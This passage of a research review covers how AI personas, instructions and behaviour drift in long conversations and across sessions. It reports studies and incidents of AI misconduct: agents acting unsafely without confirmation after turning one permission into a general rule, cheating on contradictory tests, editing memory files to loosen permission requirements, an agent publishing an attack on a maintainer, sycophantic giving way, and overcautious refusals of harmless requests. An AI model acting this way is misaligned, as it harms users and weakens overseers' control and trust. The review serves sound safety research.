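The extra weight delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. As long as a prompt token's advantage has an upper limit, enough other text will outweigh it. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, proved a version of this for most current model designs. If two different prompts come before the same text, the difference they make to the model's internal state must eventually shrink about as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. But the limit can be so high that it hardly matters. In the early layers of one small trained model, a head typically gave its most favoured token over ten million times the weight of its least favoured one. The proof therefore doesn't show how fast an instruction fades in a conversation of realistic length.

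Li and colleagues measured how much attention one head in LLaMA2-7B gave the system prompt over 12 conversations. The prompt's share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply by the next reply, after the partner's message had arrived. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, every new token would lower the share a little, no matter who wrote it. Their explanation is that the model's own words stay within the region of its internal space set by the prompt, while the partner's words bring in new directions. If that head is typical, the user's messages weaken an instruction more than the model's own replies do.

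The prompt's share of attention is also an unreliable measure of its influence. Trained models often put a lot of attention on the first token of the context, whatever it is, which researchers call an attention sink. Since the system prompt comes first, it may contain the sink, in which case a large share of attention on the prompt doesn't mean that the model is using its content.

### Is attention the cause?

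Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show only that attention to the prompt and obedience to it fall together. They then tested split-softmax, a method that increases attention to the prompt. It replaces the prompt's share of attention, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other shares so that the total stays at 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%. The model followed its instructions better but lost some accuracy on a test of general knowledge. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt during the conversation, although repetition worked better in later rounds.

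Xiang tested the cause more directly by tracking the trace a prompt leaves inside small models. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference between two prompts shrank roughly as t^(−0.6), so about a quarter of it remained after ten times as much text. Decay at the eventual rate of 1/t would leave a tenth. The trace can last longer than the prompt's share of attention suggests because later tokens absorb information from the prompt, and the model can read it from them.

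When Xiang increased attention to the prompt by just enough to offset uniform dilution, most of the fading disappeared. In the 160-million-parameter model Pythia-160m, the exponent in a late layer fell from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt lowered it only to 0.53. This is good evidence that dilution weakens a prompt's trace. But Pythia-160m has had no chat training, and a trace in a model's internal state doesn't show that the model obeys the prompt.

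Xiang's test of behaviour gives less support to dilution. The system prompt instructed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer only in French, while the user wrote in English for eight turns. The share of French fell from 0.90 in the first turn to between 0.81 and 0.87 afterwards. With extra attention to the prompt, it was between 0.90 and 0.96 in the last three turns, though with 32 conversations per condition these differences could be due to chance. A constant boost worked about as well as one that grew with the context, but the growing boost should have worked better if dilution were the whole problem. Extra attention may make a model follow its prompt more closely whatever caused the lapse, so the success of split-softmax doesn't show that attention decay caused the decline either.

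Models can also break instructions that they can still restate. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with five to eight hard constraints each. Over six turns, the user pressed for changes such as more novelty or an extra component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation. The models did so almost perfectly, yet many of the final proposals no longer met the constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs in which the model stretched or broke a constraint after restating it correctly ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

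Adherence depended on what the user asked for as well as on the number of turns. It was about a third of a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, when the user only wrote "Continue". Kruthof's results show that the constraints had not become unreadable. They don't rule out attention decay, because a request to restate the constraints directs the model's attention to them, while a request for more novelty doesn't.

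Training also changes how fast a character fades. *OSPD* (2026) compares role-playing models in dialogues of 10 and 60 turns. After ordinary fine-tuning, persona consistency fell from 82 to 60. After training on long conversations the model had generated itself, it fell only from 88.2 to 83. More turns dilute the character description in both cases, so dilution alone can't explain a difference this large. Training may work partly by changing which parts of the conversation the model attends to. *HIPO* (2026) looks for such a change in Qwen3-1.7B after training it to follow the system prompt, but cautions that attention weights are not strict causal proof.

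*Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' divergence from their goals levelled off in rewriting tasks and in a benchmark of realistic multi-turn tasks. This is another possible objection to attention decay, but dilution would also appear to level off if its effect were proportional to the prompt's share of attention. With even attention, that share drops by 7.5 percentage points between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens but by only about two more between 8,000 and 80,000.

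An instruction can also keep its effect after later text has diluted it, if the replies carry it forward. Xiang let small models write freely after prompts that differed in one detail, in wording, in genre or in language. After 512 tokens, a classifier that saw only the latest text could no longer detect the first three kinds of difference, but it could still identify the prompt's language more than 80% of the time. The first few words followed the prompt's language, and each later word followed the ones before it. A character with a distinctive voice might persist in the same way, as long as the conversation gives it chances to use that voice.

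### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, followed instructed characters for 102 rounds, longer than almost any real chat. They used seven models: Gemma 3 in 4B and 27B versions, Qwen 3 in 4B and 30B, Llama-Nemotron in 8B and 49B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system prompt described one of eight fictional characters and told the model to stay in that role and not to reveal that it was an AI, even if asked. The characters included Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the office manager Michael Scott, the vampire Lestat and the murderous computer HAL 9000. The same models also ran without a character, as a baseline.

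Each model took part in two kinds of dialogue. In the interviews, which the paper calls persona-directed, the user asked about topics such as the character's childhood, favourite books and hopes. In the goal-oriented dialogues, the user sent questions and requests that real people had put to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, so the user never reacted to what the model said, but each model wrote all its own replies.

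The researchers then cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full 102 rounds, and placed the dialogue up to each cut before questions from existing test sets. They could ask Lestat the same question at the start, after 11 rounds, after 22 and so on. The test sets covered personality, knowledge of the role, general instructions, strict rules about the form of an answer, and a mix of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful.

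A judge model scored everything except the strict rules, which a program could check. The judge's decisions about refusals matched a human's 98% of the time. On general instructions the two agreed only 58% of the time, partly because both answers being compared were often equally good. The scoring is therefore much more reliable for the safety results than for the general instructions.

| What the researchers measured | Change over the interviews | Change over the goal-oriented dialogues |
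|---|---|---|
| Staying in character, knowledge and style | Worse | Worse, by a larger amount |
| Match with the character's personality | Worse | Worse, and especially close to the baseline |
| Answers to questions about the role | Worse | Worse, by a similar amount |
| General instructions | Better, approaching the baseline | Better at first, then worse |
| Strict rules about form | No clear trend | Worse, though mostly not significantly |
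| Refusing harmful requests | More often, approaching the baseline | More often, approaching the baseline |
| Refusing harmless requests | More often | No such rise |

The characters faded even though the instruction stayed in the context. The longest dialogue had about 110,000 tokens, and each model's context window was larger than its own longest dialogue. The characters faded faster in goal-oriented dialogues than in other dialogues with the same number of tokens, so length doesn't explain the difference. If the models had attended equally to every token, the instruction would have received the same share of attention in both kinds of dialogue.

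Luz de Araujo and colleagues think tasks pull the model away from its role. Another likely reason is that a model playing a vampire has little chance to sound like one when it writes a shortbread recipe, so the conversation history contains less text in the character's voice. But answers to questions about the role got worse at about the same rate in both kinds of dialogue, so having more of this text in the history preserves some parts of a persona better than others.

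### What the character turns into

As the characters faded, the models' answers became more like those of the default assistant. To measure this, Luz de Araujo and colleagues looked for word patterns that distinguished each character's answers from the default assistant's. For example, Gaston's answers often contained "magnificent", while the default assistant's contained "as an AI". As the dialogues went on, the characters' patterns became rarer and the default assistant's more common. By the final round, the number of distinguishing patterns had fallen by 41%.

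In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model had started to follow its partner's prompt. That partner was also playing a character, while the user in *Persistent Personas?* had none for the model to pick up. The replacement for a fading character may therefore depend on who else is speaking, with the default assistant taking over when the conversation suggests no other character.

The characters started out worse than the baseline at following general instructions and improved as they faded. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues stress that fading is a loss for anyone who wanted the character. Their example is a tutor instructed to teach by asking questions, who might gradually start explaining the answers instead. Even if the explanations were all correct, the student would no longer get the lesson the operator designed.

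Larger models lost less of their character between the first round and the last, but even the largest lost a significant amount. All seven models date from 2025, so these results may overstate how quickly the leading models of December 2026 lose a character.

### Safer as they fade

At the start, the instructed characters complied with more harmful requests than the default assistant did, and they also refused more harmless ones. Over both kinds of dialogue, they refused harmful requests more often and became more like the default assistant. When asked about causing someone pain, Gemma 3 27B as Lestat answered in character with no dialogue history but flatly refused after 102 rounds of interview. A model that drifts from the default assistant changes in the opposite direction, tending to become less safe.

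The scoring probably exaggerates how unsafe the characters were at first. The judge recognized only explicit refusals, so a character that dodged a harmful request with a joke counted as complying. When asked how to shoot a local politician, Gemma 3 4B playing Michael Scott talked about exposing the politician's failings instead. The reply gave no help with violence, but it isn't a refusal under the scoring rules. Some of the later gain in safety could therefore come from models refusing more explicitly. The questions labelled as unsafe also vary in how dangerous they are, and one only asks what kind of drug crack is.

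The histories may also have contributed. They consisted of ordinary questions and mostly harmless replies, and harmless conversations between copies of a model had a similar effect. *Persistent Personas?* doesn't include a history in which the character had already agreed to something harmful, and such a history might have the opposite effect.

The characters refused more harmless requests after interviews, which a return to the default doesn't explain. They had started out refusing more of these than the baseline did, so fading should have lowered the number. After a full interview, Gemma 3 27B as Mary Sibley, a witch, refused to help stage a massacre for a television show, although it had answered the same question without a prior conversation. The refusal sounded like one from an overcautious assistant. Other refusals were in character. Gemini 2.5 Flash as Juno, a sarcastic teenager, wouldn't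 give Minnie Mouse's address because she wasn't "some Disney character's personal assistant". The extra refusals seem to have at least two sources, and only the overcautious kind looks like a return to the default assistant.

### Long coding sessions

Coding agents work for far longer than any of these dialogues lasted, and in *ContextEcho* most models lost some of the default assistant's usual manner after a long coding session. This is drift from the default rather than the fading of an instructed character, but the comparison is useful. The assistant's character comes mainly from training, so dilution of an instruction can't be the main reason it weakens.

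The 57 sessions came from 29 volunteers who had used the coding tools Claude Code or Codex CLI. The researchers used one session with 1,242 user turns to compare 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral, Cohere, NVIDIA, Alibaba, Meta and Moonshot. The 25 questions cover identity, experience, preferences, the relationship with the user and the model's view of itself as a coder. The main results use only the five coding questions, and for 22 of the 23 models the effect was smaller across all 25.

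Most models moved by less than one step on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 3. The drop relative to filler text, averaged over 12 points in the session, ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B, which became slightly more like an assistant, to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.6 dropped by 1.00, but the researchers tested it at only one point.

The effect didn't grow with length, even when the model saw complete histories instead of the roughly 30,000 characters of a session used in most tests. Shortening the history didn't help either. When a session gets too long, the coding tool replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03. The history's content mattered more than its length. On the same model, Claude Code sessions caused about twice as much drift as Codex sessions, possibly because the model was imitating the manner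 of the agent that wrote the text.

The models' manner and stated preferences changed, rather than their identity, but the change had some practical drawbacks. When asked for only a single command, the four Anthropic models in this test added other text more often after a real session than after filler. Several other companies' models kept to the format but wrote much longer answers. When models continued the same coding task with tools, a real history from that task made their next tool call more accurate, probably because the history contained the right file names and error messages. None of the tests included a harmful request, so *ContextEcho* gives no evidence on whether long coding sessions make a model less safe.

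## Characters carried from one session to the next

A new session starts with an empty context, which software then fills with stored text. The model can resume a character from an earlier session only if something in that text prompts it to.

### What the software carries over

The simplest method is to replay the earlier conversation in full, but this soon takes up too much space. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) describes a companion system that keeps the latest turns word for word and folds older ones into a summary of key facts, changes of emotion, commitments and unresolved topics. After each session, the system also updates the persona's stored impressions of the user, keeping preferences, the state of the relationship and recurring concerns, and discarding passing events and repeated goodbyes. The next session receives these impressions as background knowledge rather than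 as dialogue.

A stored record can change each time software rewrites it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising loses nuance, so the record can come to overstate or understate a preference the user expressed. Summaries also don't reliably return a model to its default assistant persona. In *ContextEcho*, compaction left the models' drift almost unchanged on average.

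Some agents keep their character in files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the files used by OpenClaw, a program that runs a model as a personal agent. SOUL.md describes the persona, its tone and its limits. IDENTITY.md gives its name, AGENTS.md contains operating rules, and MEMORY.md holds long-term memories. An agent can edit its own configuration, so it may have written some of its own instructions.

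A persona file works as an instruction when software sends it with the system prompt, while replaying an earlier conversation continues the persona's gradual build-up. An agent resumed in a new session usually gets both, so it is hard to tell which one maintains the character. In one case, a software fault separated the two.

### The agent that stopped answering as Paul

In February 2026, a personal agent named Paul, running on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.5, responded to an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. It also denied that it could message its user on Discord, even though they were chatting there at the time. It went back to normal when the user objected. Before this, a timer had been sending it "heartbeat" messages, which prompted it to check whether anything needed attention. Fraile Navarro, who investigated the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who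 Is Speaking?* (October 2026), first suspected that these repetitive exchanges had displaced the persona.

Testing ruled out that explanation, as the agent showed no sign of the problem in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation. The problem occurred because the software sent the persona when it started a session but left it out when it resumed one. In one logged session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while all 21 messages of the conversation history stayed in place. The heartbeat instructions and the details of the chat channel disappeared along with the persona.

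Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault. Each session in the main experiment had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, followed by the user's original greeting. A session counted as a failure if the agent treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognise the channel, or leaked the code it uses to acknowledge a heartbeat.

| Persona instruction | What came before the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
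| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | A human exchange rich in the persona | 0 of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else |
| Missing, then restored for the test | Resumed session | 10 of 10 sessions recovered |
| Missing, then restored in the same conversation | A reply that treated Paul as someone else | 5 of 5 agents answered as Paul again |

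All ten sessions failed after one heartbeat, seven of ten after seven, and all ten after fifteen, so more heartbeats didn't raise the failure rate. Repetition only changed how the agents failed. Half of the replies after one heartbeat contained only the acknowledgement code, but none did after fifteen, when the agents more often explained that the message wasn't for them.

The conversation could sustain the persona without the instruction, but only if it contained enough of Paul. One heartbeat, an automated status check, was enough to undo this in most sessions. Fraile Navarro notes that comparing heartbeats with human exchanges changes two things at once, because a heartbeat is automated and contains nothing about Paul. If a model infers who is speaking from the whole context, the lack of content probably matters more, because a status check would suit any software assistant and so doesn't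 add evidence for Paul the way a human exchange with him does.

All the tests used one model in one software setup, and the heartbeats came in quick succession rather than over days. Even 46 tests without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. It is also unclear whether an agent that stopped being Paul returned to the default character from its training or followed the only instruction it still had. That instruction was the system prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, whose assistant is Claude.

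### A persona in the context and the persona that answers

Fraile Navarro distinguishes represented identity, in which the context contains information about a persona, from enacted identity, in which the model speaks as that persona. In the resumed sessions, Paul was still in the conversation history, so the agents could talk about him, but they no longer used "I" to mean Paul.

This change can go unnoticed. The original greeting exposed the problem because it addressed Paul by name. When Fraile Navarro left the name out, none of ten agents without the persona instruction treated Paul as someone else, and their replies seemed normal. But when asked "who am I talking to right now?", all ten identified themselves as Claude.

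The recovery in the original incident may have been just as superficial. In the experiment, the user's objection restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. Of 18 agents that had recovered this way, only one still identified as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the instruction throughout.

Fraile Navarro revised the scoring for this last comparison after seeing the replies. Agents with the instruction typically said that they were Paul, with Opus 4.5 "under the hood". Under the original rules, three model judges disagreed about whether such answers counted as Paul, accepting from 6 to all 17. All three still found a difference between the two groups, so the revision affects only the size of the result.

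The agents that answered as Paul also named the model behind him, and "I'm Claude" is a truthful answer, so no agent pretended to be human. The honesty problem is that a user may believe Paul is still answering under the operator's rules when those rules are no longer in the context. Fraile Navarro is particularly concerned about healthcare, where an undisclosed change could affect what patients reveal and who is accountable for the advice.

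The software that delivered the replies could also hide the fault, because it would have silently dropped 9 of the 37 failed replies and removed the stray heartbeat code from 19 of the others before the user saw them. Another OpenClaw user independently reported the same fault three months after the incident. The developers then made the software send the persona on every turn by default, but kept the old behaviour as an option.

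### Notes that turn a request into a rule

Memory can change what an agent does without changing who it says it is. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) started with harmless coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The researchers then gave the agent a simulated high-stakes task in a new session, along with either the full transcript of the chore or the agent's own note about it. In this task, the agent should have asked the user or run a check before acting.

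This comes close to comparing the two routes, because the model receives the same events either as conversation or as something like an instruction. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of episodes. With transcripts, they did so in 10% to 60%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. With notes, the range was 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus. The chores all involved coding, but the agents were about as careless with everyday tasks as with code.

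The difference between notes and transcripts depended on the task. When the new task involved a single action, notes led to 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions as transcripts did. When the agent had to apply a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either form of memory.

One likely reason for the difference is that the notes left out the circumstances of the request. Sonnet wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. In another version, the user asked the agent to prioritise speed "here", but only 32 of 575 notes tied this to the task at hand. Broader notes did not consistently lead to more unsafe actions, though, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. A transcript may also have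 less effect because the model can see that the permission concerned a to-do file.

Liang and colleagues found a similar effect on cheating. Agents spent ten sessions legitimately updating outdated tests for correct code. They then faced a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so a program can pass only by violating the specification. With its own notes from the earlier sessions, Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of runs, up from 29%, while Claude Fable 5 was barely affected. Other notes made models more sycophantic or more critical.

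Ordinary conversation can also leave such rules in an agent's files. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran 24-turn conversations about everyday assistance with four models on OpenClaw, then examined changes to the agent's files. They scored each edit for whether it loosened the need for permission, widened the use of tools or encouraged the agent to act unchecked, and gave more weight to important files. Average scores ranged from 3.90 for Grok 4.20 to 6.66 for MiniMax M2.7. For comparison, an edit to MEMORY.md rated two out of three for severity on all three counts would score 6.

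Most of the risky edits were in the memory files, not the persona files, so an operator who checked only SOUL.md would miss them. But the score measures what the agent wrote, not what it later did, and human reviewers considered many of the flagged edits minor. The conversations were also less neutral than "routine" suggests, since one of the seven scenarios was designed around the erosion of confirmation. Conversations based on real chat logs produced lower scores, though still above zero.

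### When the persona file itself changes

If memories carry part of a character, restoring the persona file may not restore the behaviour. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. The agent began with a self-description that emphasised caution and uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with a decisive one, let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then put the cautious description back. A judge model scored how decisive the answers were. The score was 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 with the edited description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

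(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The test used only five tasks and lacked an important control, an agent that had stored the same memories under the cautious description all along. The users' preference for speed might have made that agent equally decisive.

A follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 measured changes in the meaning of the answers and gave ratios of about 0.8. But its memories were 50 prewritten technical questions and answers, the same whatever description the agent had, so they couldn't have carried anything over from the edited character. Tallam acknowledges that the follow-up can't distinguish a lasting effect from the effect of adding any text to the context.

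Outside the laboratory, it can be impossible to tell whether a character was set by instruction or built up over time. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code for the Python library matplotlib. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces the agent's persona file, which its anonymous operator later supplied. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right and an invitation to update the file as it learned who it was. The operator didn't know when the line about not standing down was added.

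Some lines of the file contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read like AI writing. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. If the agent acted without direction, Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote some of the file and the agent added to it. The persona would then be partly instructed and partly developed from the agent's own experience, and only earlier versions of the file could show how much of each.

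*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites the case as documented personality drift, a stronger conclusion than Shambaugh's. None of the agents in that study was allowed to edit its own SOUL.md. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes another personal agent system, warns that repeated edits could make an agent unsuitable for its assigned role and says that the system's developers have no way to detect this.

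### Personas that users rebuild

Users can also carry a persona across sessions by hand. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez read hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts, looking for people who believed a persona had awakened in their chatbot. Most cases seemed to start with ChatGPT 4o. Many users saved documents, which Lopez calls "spores", that defined their persona so they could bring it back in a new chat. They shared guides to making these documents, and some moved their persona to another company's model, often because the chatbot suggested it.

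Users credited ChatGPT's ability to remember past chats, and it may have helped. But OpenAI introduced that feature on April 10, 2025, and the surge in reports began around the start of that month, so Lopez considers a March 27 update the more likely main cause. The activity declined in August, when OpenAI retired ChatGPT 4o.

When a user restores a persona from a saved document, the persona is set by instruction, even if it first took months of conversation to develop. Its return shows that the description works and that the user wants the persona back, but not that the model had any lasting tendency to play it.

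Lopez's interpretation goes well beyond these observations. Lopez considers whether the personas are best understood as friends, parasites or enemies, and thinks they most likely spread like parasites, without malice, mainly by reinforcing users' false beliefs. One reader objected that people who believe they have met a sentient being in trouble would naturally try to help it, so the explanation should start from that belief. Lopez replied that altruism was part of it, but that the personas also inflated users' sense of their own importance. *Persona Parasitology*, a later response, examines what the comparison with parasites would predict.

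The evidence can't settle this dispute. People who post about a persona on Reddit probably differ from those who keep theirs private, so it is unclear how common these personas were or how their users usually saw them.

Studies of companion chatbots tend to measure users' reactions rather than follow the chatbot's character from its first session. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared chatbots with and without memory over several sessions. Participants found the chatbot increasingly competent in every condition, and memory made no significant difference to how appropriate they found its replies. These ratings don't show whether the chatbot's character stayed the same, and users might not notice a change, as the normal-seeming agents in Fraile Navarro's experiment suggest. *Layered Observation of Persona Drift in Long-Running LLM Companions* (2026) tracks the companion itself and reports drift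 over about 60 days. It covers only one companion and one user, so the drift could be due to that user's habits as easily as to anything the system stored.

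## Sycophancy and false beliefs in long conversations

A chatbot can keep its name and manner for months and still come to agree with almost everything its user writes. Researchers usually study this as sycophancy rather than as a change of persona, but a user may see little difference when an assistant that used to point out mistakes starts acting like an admirer.

### Agreeing, mirroring and giving way

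Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use "sycophancy" for behaviours as different as accepting a false claim, praising too much and holding back criticism. In long conversations, it helps to separate agreeing, mirroring and giving way. If a user believes they have designed an engine that runs without fuel, a model agrees when it says the engine works, mirrors when it takes on the user's tone, and gives way when it objects at first but drops the objection after the user insists.

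Suppose a user who distrusts physicists claims to have designed an engine that cannot in fact work. A model agrees if it tells the user that the engine will work, or that only a rare mind could have thought of it. It mirrors the user's outlook if it explains energy policy as someone who distrusts physicists would, even if it never endorses the engine. It gives way if it first explains why no such engine can work, but concedes the point after three objections with no new argument. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls overly affirming or flattering replies "agreement sycophancy" and excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint "perspective sycophancy".

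Each behaviour could build up over a conversation for a different reason. Agreement can lead to more agreement, because each agreeable reply stays in the context as evidence that this speaker agrees with people. Mirroring depends on what the model can infer about the user, who reveals more with each message. Giving way may need only repetition, since the model could concede at each new objection.

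Only self-reinforcing agreement clearly involves a new character. A model that mirrors the user may be the same assistant with more information, and one that gives way to the user may be the same assistant under more pressure. Changing the subject would help to distinguish a new character from the same assistant. A model that has become an admirer of the user should also overpraise the user's poetry, while one that has only conceded a point about engines should still correct a mistake about history.

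### Repeated pressure

SYCON Bench (Hong et al., 2025) tests a model in a debate of several turns, measuring when it first gives way and how often it changes its position. Either measure can mislead without the other. Suppose one model gives in at the second turn and never recovers, while another holds out until the fourth and then wavers. The first model looks steadier by number of changes because it changes its position only once, even though it agrees with something false for most of the debate.

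Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that SYCON Bench follows a fixed script and doesn't distinguish giving in to the user from changing position for a good reason. A model that drops a claim because the user has produced a relevant document is behaving correctly.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) separates giving way from agreeing at the outset by excluding conversations in which the model endorsed the target answer on its first turn. The planned design had 2,600 conversations for each of eight models, with each of 200 items tested under 13 kinds of pressure. In the fabricated-history condition, models with reasoning switched off adopted the target answer in 188 of 1,430 conversations (13.1%).

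The content of what the user repeats also seems to matter. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Wrong opinions stated over several rounds changed more answers than a single round did. Objections with no content changed 0.8% of answers in Gemma 2 9B and 10.7% in Mistral 7B, the lowest rate of any condition for each model. Llama 3.1 8B, however, changed 38.6% of its answers after such objections, more than the 32.8% it changed after a single round of wrong opinions.

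A model can agree more and more over a conversation even if it responds only to the latest turn. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing personas and tracked how they came to agree. A first-order Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the current one, described their agreement well, even though the copies had the whole conversation in context.

Suppose a model that disagrees with the user has a 10% chance of switching to agreement at each turn, and a model that agrees has a 2% chance of switching back. A model that starts out disagreeing will be agreeing 10% of the time after one turn, 39% after five and 60% after ten, before levelling off at 83%. The rise comes from the imbalance between the two chances, which stay the same throughout, so it doesn't require any lasting change in the model's character. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding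 that the latest message largely predicts a model's position on the Assistant Axis.

### Thirty-eight users' own histories

Most tests of sycophancy use invented conversations or no conversation at all. Jain and colleagues instead had 38 students at US colleges spend two weeks asking GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. Each student had one continuous conversation, with an average of 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens.

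The researchers then placed these histories before requests for personal advice. They adapted ten scenarios from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had decided they had. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority vote of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

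Each model gave advice with no context, after the user's history, and with a memory profile (a summary of the user drawn from that history). As a control, each model also gave advice after unrelated conversations of the same length about facts and writing tasks. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Unrelated conversations | User's history | Memory profile |
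|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | not given | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not given | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |

The real histories had little effect on Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini. They added 12 points in Gemini, but unrelated conversations added 9, so most of the increase did not depend on the particular user. How accurately a model inferred the user's personality made no significant difference. Llama's results are less reliable because it produced gibberish after many of the contexts, so the researchers excluded 38% of the user histories and 55% of the unrelated conversations.

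Memory profiles had a much larger effect on three of the models than raw histories, which are closer to a persona built up over a conversation. But the profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. If so, the largest increases in the study come from something close to an instructed persona. Giving a model the profile without the instruction, or the history with it, would show whether the profile or the instruction is responsible.

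Mirroring, by contrast, depended on whether the model could work out the user's politics from their history. Participants read explanations of ten political topics, written with and without their history, and rated on a four-point scale how well each matched their own views. Including the history made no significant difference by itself. But a history that gave a very accurate picture of the user's politics raised the rating by about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini, compared with one that revealed nothing about them.

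Participants rated the two explanations differently 48% of the time. Some of these differences may not be due to the history, because a model also words its answer differently each time it runs. The study didn't include pairs of explanations both written without a history, which would have shown how much of the difference was chance.

The model's role may also matter. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Personalisation made the models more emotionally supportive, but its effect on their independence of judgement depended on their role.

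### Length and content

A long history differs from a short one in how much text it contains and in what that text shows about the speaker. Prasad (2026), in *The Behavioral Ratchet*, separated these two factors in 80,433 trials on six open models. Each trial filled between 0% and 100% of a context of about 32,000 tokens with invented conversation. The user then stated something wrong and asked the model to confirm it.

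In the three types of invented conversation, the model agreed with the user, corrected the user, or discussed neutral subjects such as cooking and travel. For each type, the table gives the share of subsequent answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged sycophantic. The last column gives the change in percentage points from an empty context to a full one.

| Model | After agreement | After neutral talk | After correction | Change with length |
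|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3N (about 4B) | 41.2% | 36.2% | 25.1% | +10.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 25.3% | 23.1% | 15.6% | +8.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27.9% | 26.6% | 13.6% | +3.7 |
| Mistral 24B | 5.6% | 3.8% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.6% | 5.7% | 3.7% | −1.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 10.2% | 5.8% | 4.2% | +3.4 |

In every model, a history of agreement led to 1.6 to 2.7 times as much sycophancy as a history of correction. Prasad concludes that the pattern of the conversation matters more than its length. The figures support this, although the margin is small in Qwen 7B, where the effect was 9.7 points for pattern and 8.1 for length. Prasad also describes the larger models as unaffected by length, but sycophancy in Qwen 72B rose from 4.6% to 8.0%, a large relative increase.

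Measured against neutral conversation, corrections account for most of the gap in the three smaller models. They made the models less sycophantic, while agreement added only one to five points. In Mixtral, correction lowered sycophancy by 13 points and agreement raised it by 1.3. In DeepSeek and Qwen 72B, agreement had the larger effect. A small model may already behave much like one that agrees with everyone, so further agreement adds little information about the speaker, while a correction is less expected and adds more.

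The effect also reverses easily, so "ratchet" is an odd name for it. When Prasad inserted corrections into a half-full context, one was enough to reset the large models, while the small ones needed five to ten. In histories that mixed the types, even 10% correction, or four or five of the 40 to 50 exchanges per trial, gave strong protection. This is encouraging for attempts to keep a model steady by grounding it periodically.

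These histories were much more uniform than real ones. Prasad wrote only ten exchanges of each type, so a full context repeated each about six times. The model had not written any of the replies attributed to it. A real conversation with the same share of agreement might therefore have a weaker effect, or a stronger one if the agreement was about the question at issue.

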